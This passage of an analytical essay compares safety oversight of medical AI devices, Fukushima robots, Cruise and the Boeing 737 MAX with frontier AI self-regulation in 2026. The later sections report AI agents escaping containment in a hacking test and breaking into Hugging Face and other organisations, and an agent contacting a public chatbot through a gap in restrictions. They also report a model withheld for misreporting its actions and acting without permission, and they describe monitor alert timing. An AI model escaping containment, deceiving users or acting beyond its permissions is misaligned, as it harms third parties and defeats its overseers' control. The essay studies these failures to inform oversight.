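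Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 of these devices to recall records up to November 2024. Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, studied a largely overlapping period:

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
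|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices had their recall within 458 days |
| Missing clinical evidence | 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the rate of recall (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

The 43.4% is a share of 182 recalls, not of devices, and some devices had several recalls. By Lee and colleagues' figures, only about 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year. The early months still look riskier, since the share then fell to about 1.6% a year for the next two years and 0.9% a year for the two after that. These figures allow for the shorter follow-up of the newest devices.

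The link between missing clinical evidence and recalls is less certain. Lee and colleagues found a clear association, but the interval in the newer study by Ren and colleagues includes 1, which would mean no difference. Their conclusion that missing information goes with a higher chance of recall is therefore stronger than their interval supports. Even a firm association would not prove that trials prevent recalls, because a company that skips trials may be careless in other ways.

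Recalls are also a poor measure of injury. The most common reason in Lee and colleagues' data was a diagnostic or measurement error, which might harm many patients or none. A company that monitors its products closely may recall more of them than one that does not. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. The same article cites a review which found that even AI with strong clinical data before release often does worse in ordinary hospitals, so more trials would not reveal every problem.

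### Comparing a victim with an estimate

The woman in San Francisco had doctors, lawyers and several investigations to establish what had happened to her. No worker at Fukushima can show that a robot from 2001 would have spared him a particular dose. If one of them develops cancer, nobody can tell whether that dose caused it. In principle the harm from delay is a simple subtraction:

harm from delay = harm without the machine − harm there would have been with it

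People can measure the first quantity, but they have to imagine the second. Satoshi Tadokoro, a roboticist at Tohoku University, told the Asahi Shimbun that ten more years of development would have improved the six robots enough to reduce workers' exposure in 2011. He may well be right, but an estimate of how much depends on several guesses. Suppose crews received a total of 1,000 person-millisieverts before the PackBots went in:

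| Invented assumption | Hopeful | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dose from jobs the robots could do | 60% | 20% |
| Chance that the robots still work | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that a trained crew is ready | 90% | 30% |
| Expected dose saved (person-millisieverts) | 486 | 18 |

The estimate based on optimistic assumptions is 27 times the one based on skeptical assumptions. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, so supporters and opponents of early use can each cite an estimate that favors their side.

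Estimating the harm from haste takes some of the same guesswork. The Nissan had already hit the woman before the taxi did, and a human driver in the taxi's place might have hit her too. The investigators were sure only that a human driver would not be expected to drive off afterwards, so the dragging is the clearest harm to attribute to Cruise. Any crashes that its cars avoided over five million miles count in its favor, though the people who were spared don't know it.

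Hindsight distorts the evidence on both delay and haste. Japan's discarded robots became famous because an accident happened. If another country scrapped its emergency robots and never had an accident, it saved money and drew no press attention. Likewise, a company that releases a device too early but by luck avoids a recall will not appear in a study of recalls.

Operators could make the estimates much better by recording the dose workers receive from each job before a robot takes over. As an invented example, suppose Sellafield's staff take 300 swabs a day, each swab takes two minutes, and the dose rate is 0.01 millisieverts an hour. Their collective dose would be 0.1 person-millisieverts a day, or 25 in a year of 250 working days. If robots took over half the swabs, the collective dose would fall by 12.5 person-millisieverts a year, minus whatever dose people receive while cleaning and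 repairing the robots. A site that already measures its workers' doses could collect the real numbers. It could also record each robot it decides not to use, with the reason and the expected dose reduction, so that someone could check the decision five years later.

### What each side can fairly claim

The evidence does not show whether delay or haste has done more harm overall. The figures for each measure different things, and the worst known cases are not typical. Haste can also do far more harm than one severe injury, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

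Supporters of earlier use can argue that readiness comes from practice. The PackBot was available because soldiers had used it for years, while Japan's prototypes had never been in regular use. They can also argue that early permission doesn't have to end badly, since Waymo was allowed to charge passengers when Cruise was and went on to build its record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But they can't fairly cite Fukushima as a case of regulators blocking a good robot, or of the consequences of demanding too much evidence about AI.

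Advocates of full assurance can argue that a good record misses rare situations, that Cruise ignored several warnings, and that some evidence links missing clinical trials to recalls. But the recall figures don't show that most medical AI is unsafe, since more than 90% of the devices in both studies had no recall. Requiring complete evidence before using any robot would also have kept out the PackBots, which TEPCO sent in without being sure they would survive. That risk was reasonable because a broken PackBot would have cost about $120,000 and the alternative was to send a person.

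People who favour confinement can point to the easiest precaution missed in any of these cases, a rule that the taxi must stay still after hitting someone until a person has checked. They can also cite Sellafield's gradual approach, in which robots started with inspection and people kept control of the difficult movements. But the Cruise case is also difficult for them. The taxi pulled out of traffic as a safety measure, and it dragged the person because its designers had not considered that someone might be under the car.

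## Whether developers can judge their own controls

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the checking of safety work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The software at fault had no learned component, so engineers could read every line and compare it with a specification. The crashes show that a company can misjudge its own controls even without the problems that neural networks add.

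### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different place, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes this in detail. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

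On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. A third pilot, travelling in the spare seat, told them to use two switches that cut power to that part of the controls, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention using the switches.

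The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

### Why the rating mattered

Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as a "major" hazard, according to Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an aviation blog post that draws on the final Lion Air accident report. The post questions why Boeing did not choose the next category up, "hazardous", since MCAS could activate repeatedly and so push the nose down without limit.

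In aviation, a failure's severity category determines how often it may happen. The usual guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flying hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. If pilots always recover, the failure only adds to their workload, and "major" is a fair rating. If one crew in ten fails to recover, the failure will cause a crash about once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophe. The rating therefore depended almost entirely on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

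Boeing had a reason to doubt that assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. One slow response can't show how often crews would fail, but it was a very good reason to test more crews. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

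In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed, but did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if parts of it failed. The chief project engineer who approved the change later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had caught a test pilot off guard. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

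The NTSB found that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. It also criticised the FAA's guidance for letting manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how pilots cope with several alarms at once. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* urged the FAA to act.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules, although Boeing pays them. One practical reason for this arrangement is that the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its maker.

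Some of these representatives noticed the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 another raised concerns after a test flight, but Boeing colleagues discounted them, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA. Neither warning led to an adequate change in the design. At least four representatives knew about the test pilot's 10-second response time, and the committee found no evidence that any of them reported it.

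Representatives sometimes accepted the company's decisions. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", and a representative agreed. Another consented to a three-year delay in fixing an alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had found that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. It delivered about 200 of them before the first crash without telling customers about the fault.

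A 2016 Boeing survey helps explain why representatives stayed silent. Of those who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey may exaggerate the problem because it covers only people who chose to answer. Even a much smaller share would be worrying, though, because these representatives are useful to the regulator mainly for their willingness to object.

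Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general broadly agreed, finding in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that they had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, and its guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft. The inspector general made 14 recommendations and doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably spot the next serious problem at Boeing. Stricter enforcement of the same process might therefore not have caught the problems with MCAS either.

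### When delay costs the decider money

Boeing was competing with Airbus' A320neo, and managers on the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Boeing also had a financial stake in one safety decision. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, it would have to cut the price of each aircraft it delivered by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. With 200 firm orders and 191 options, the cuts would total between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing had recognised early on that MCAS could lead the FAA to require that training.

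A simple model shows why such costs matter. A company that looks only at its own money will go ahead whenever

*p* × *L* < *D*

Here *D* is what the delay costs the company, *p* is the chance of an accident that the delay would prevent, and *L* is what the accident would cost the company. Suppose the delay costs $200 million and an accident would cost the company $20 billion. The company goes ahead if it thinks the chance of an accident is below 1%. If the accident would cost society as a whole $100 billion, and nobody else loses anything from the delay, the company should wait unless the chance is below 0.2%. If the chance is between 0.2% and 1%, an honest company with correct figures will still go ahead, which is the wrong decision for everyone else.

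The company also estimates *p* itself, and its managers have a reason to prefer a low number. Even without lying, an engineer who has to choose between "major" and "hazardous" on thin evidence may choose the category that keeps the project on schedule.

A regulator can have the opposite bias, which Fingleton complains about, and treat *D* as zero. Taking the decision away from the company therefore removes the company's bias but may introduce the regulator's.

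### Frontier AI companies in 2026

Frontier AI companies have more freedom to judge their own controls than Boeing had. They write most of their own safety tests, run them, set the pass mark and decide what to do about a failure. They also have some legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework relating its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, but its own Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it defines and manages the most serious risks.

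In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the change also weakens the rule when competition is closest, which is when a company is most likely to cut corners.

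In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

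Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Its reasons included the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have what the company calls critical hacking abilities. At the end of August, six months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

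OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month, an agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked it questions. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again.

OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. She said it was also more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

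### A safety case for a training run

In response, OpenAI borrowed an idea from nuclear power and aviation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for a reactor.

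The idea was already familiar in AI research. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace this idea to safety-critical industries.

A news summary in Chinese, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The documents have to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, the company should publish what it found.

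| | British nuclear plant | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety case | The operator | OpenAI, with a written dissent by another employee |
| Who can refuse | The regulator, ONR | The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist |
| Who else checks | Independent assessors | Internal oversight bodies, and auditors with enough access to test the claims |
| What the evidence is about | A plant with a finished design | A model that changes as the run goes on |
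| Typical evidence | Barriers, component tests, operating history | Behaviour tests, attempts to break containment, monitoring records |

A company writes the safety case in both columns, so that alone is no objection to OpenAI's version. The important difference is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Three vetoes are better than one, but they are less independent than they look because the leaders all rely on the same documents and may miss the same flaw. The written dissent is a sensible remedy because it gives one person the job of looking for what the others left out.

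The two engineering problems also differ, because a training run is meant to produce abilities that the model did not have at the start. Adelard's objection to systems that keep learning in service therefore applies even more to training. In the safety case for a run, OpenAI can describe the container, the monitors and when it will stop and reassess, but not the finished model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training because it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. These attempts are useful evidence, but the model in training may become more capable than any of the existing models used to test the containment.

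The monitors are also slow compared with the systems they watch. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Staff then have another 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the work. An agent could act for an hour before then. That is still much faster than in July, when OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to link it to its own agents. Whether an hour is short enough depends on what the agent can reach, so containment matters more than monitoring.

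### What has happened since October

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems for human error. He thinks the industry's culture is the problem and that new rules alone won't fix it, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

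OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that they broke its policies on sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the researchers believe they were fired for advocating safety. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before sharing a concern with an outside evaluator, much as some of Boeing's representatives worried about reporting pressure.

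The independence of OpenAI's safety staff was already in question before the breach became public. In July, the company had placed its safety teams under a vice president who runs both research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the chief research officer's explanation that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Combining the teams can give safety staff an earlier say in how a model develops, but it also means they report to someone responsible for the research they may need to stop.

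On 22 October, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, published a summary of their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher and that the two found several weaknesses OpenAI had missed. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only the broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The two researchers needed only three weeks, so the review is good evidence that outsiders find things insiders overlook.

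In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out many of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
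| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's behaviour tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

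These are serious organisations with worthwhile questions, but they have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. She adds that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

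Apollo's publication terms are better than some. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This lack of checking was the most important failure when Boeing's representatives stayed silent.

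On 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It acknowledged that this slows releases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI has therefore put at least part of the September proposal into practice, though outsiders will learn little from it unless they can read the safety cases.

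### Two readings of the pauses

The pauses are some evidence in favor of self-regulation. OpenAI gave up a finished model it could have sold, and held back other work for weeks. According to Help Net Security, the stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Boeing, by contrast, kept delivering aircraft with an alert it knew was broken.

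But GPT-6.1 Astra was a fairly easy case, because few customers want a model that misreports what it has done and takes steps they did not approve. Altman described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that puts only outsiders at risk, since the company would bear most of the losses from waiting and very little of the harm.

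Critics can reply that the controls came after the capability. OpenAI extended its monitoring, cut its training systems off from the internet and tightened its isolation of agents after its agents had broken into another company. None of these measures required a new discovery. In nuclear work, containment has to be ready before the hazardous material arrives. The September escape also suggests that OpenAI had resumed some work before its containment was good enough.

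The two readings are compatible. OpenAI has shown that it will stop when something goes wrong, but it has given much less evidence that it can tell beforehand when to stop. Stopping only after a failure might be tolerable while failures are small and reversible, as people who favour early use would argue. It would be a poor way to manage a system whose first serious failure could spread beyond anyone's control, because the pause would come too late.

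The handful of decisions in 2026 is too small to settle the question, but future pauses could help. The case for self-restraint will get stronger if most of them follow the company's own tests, as the decision on GPT-6.1 did, but the critics will be right if most follow harm or unauthorised contact with the outside world.

### Checks from outside

A licensing regulator can refuse permission before work starts, however much the company would lose by waiting. The 737 MAX shows that this power is useless if the regulator doesn't understand what it is approving. The power can also fail when the regulator's managers overrule its technical experts. The House committee describes cases in which FAA managers did this and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

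A regulator would find it harder to understand frontier AI, where most of the experts work for the companies. It would also struggle to keep up with releases. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 about a month after GPT-6, while the White House gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor. A regulator that examined every model from scratch would either hold up the industry for years or start to approve documents it had barely read.

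A regulator might do better to license the facility where a company trains its models. Rules about internet access, isolation and emergency shutdown change more slowly than models do, and an inspector can test them without understanding a neural network. The company would need new permission when its models became more capable than those used to test the containment. Like a strong glovebox, this approach protects people only while the hazard stays inside, so it does nothing about a model that behaves badly after release.

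Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal requirement has a clear advantage over an agreement that a company can decline to renew. How much the audits achieve will depend on who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and what happens after a bad result. A 2028 start is also late for an industry where the most capable model can change within weeks.

Embedded evaluators can start now and see more of the daily work than an annual auditor would. But the company sets the terms, and so far it has given them little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human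 researcher's. By comparison, the House committee spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX, received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Critics can nonetheless hold the companies to their public promise, and the accord has had some effect. OpenAI cites it as a reason for the November assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

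The courts may also impose a check. In September Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control". These claims are still unproven, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, but it can force a company to hand over documents that a voluntary assessor would not see.

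Shared rules could ease the pressure to race. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models cross each of a series of agreed limits. OpenAI's reasoning resembles Anthropic's in February, that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals, but OpenAI proposes a common rule instead of a weaker one. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI's first proposed check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open both the limit and what a company must do to pass. If the companies settle those two questions among themselves, they will still be judging their own controls.
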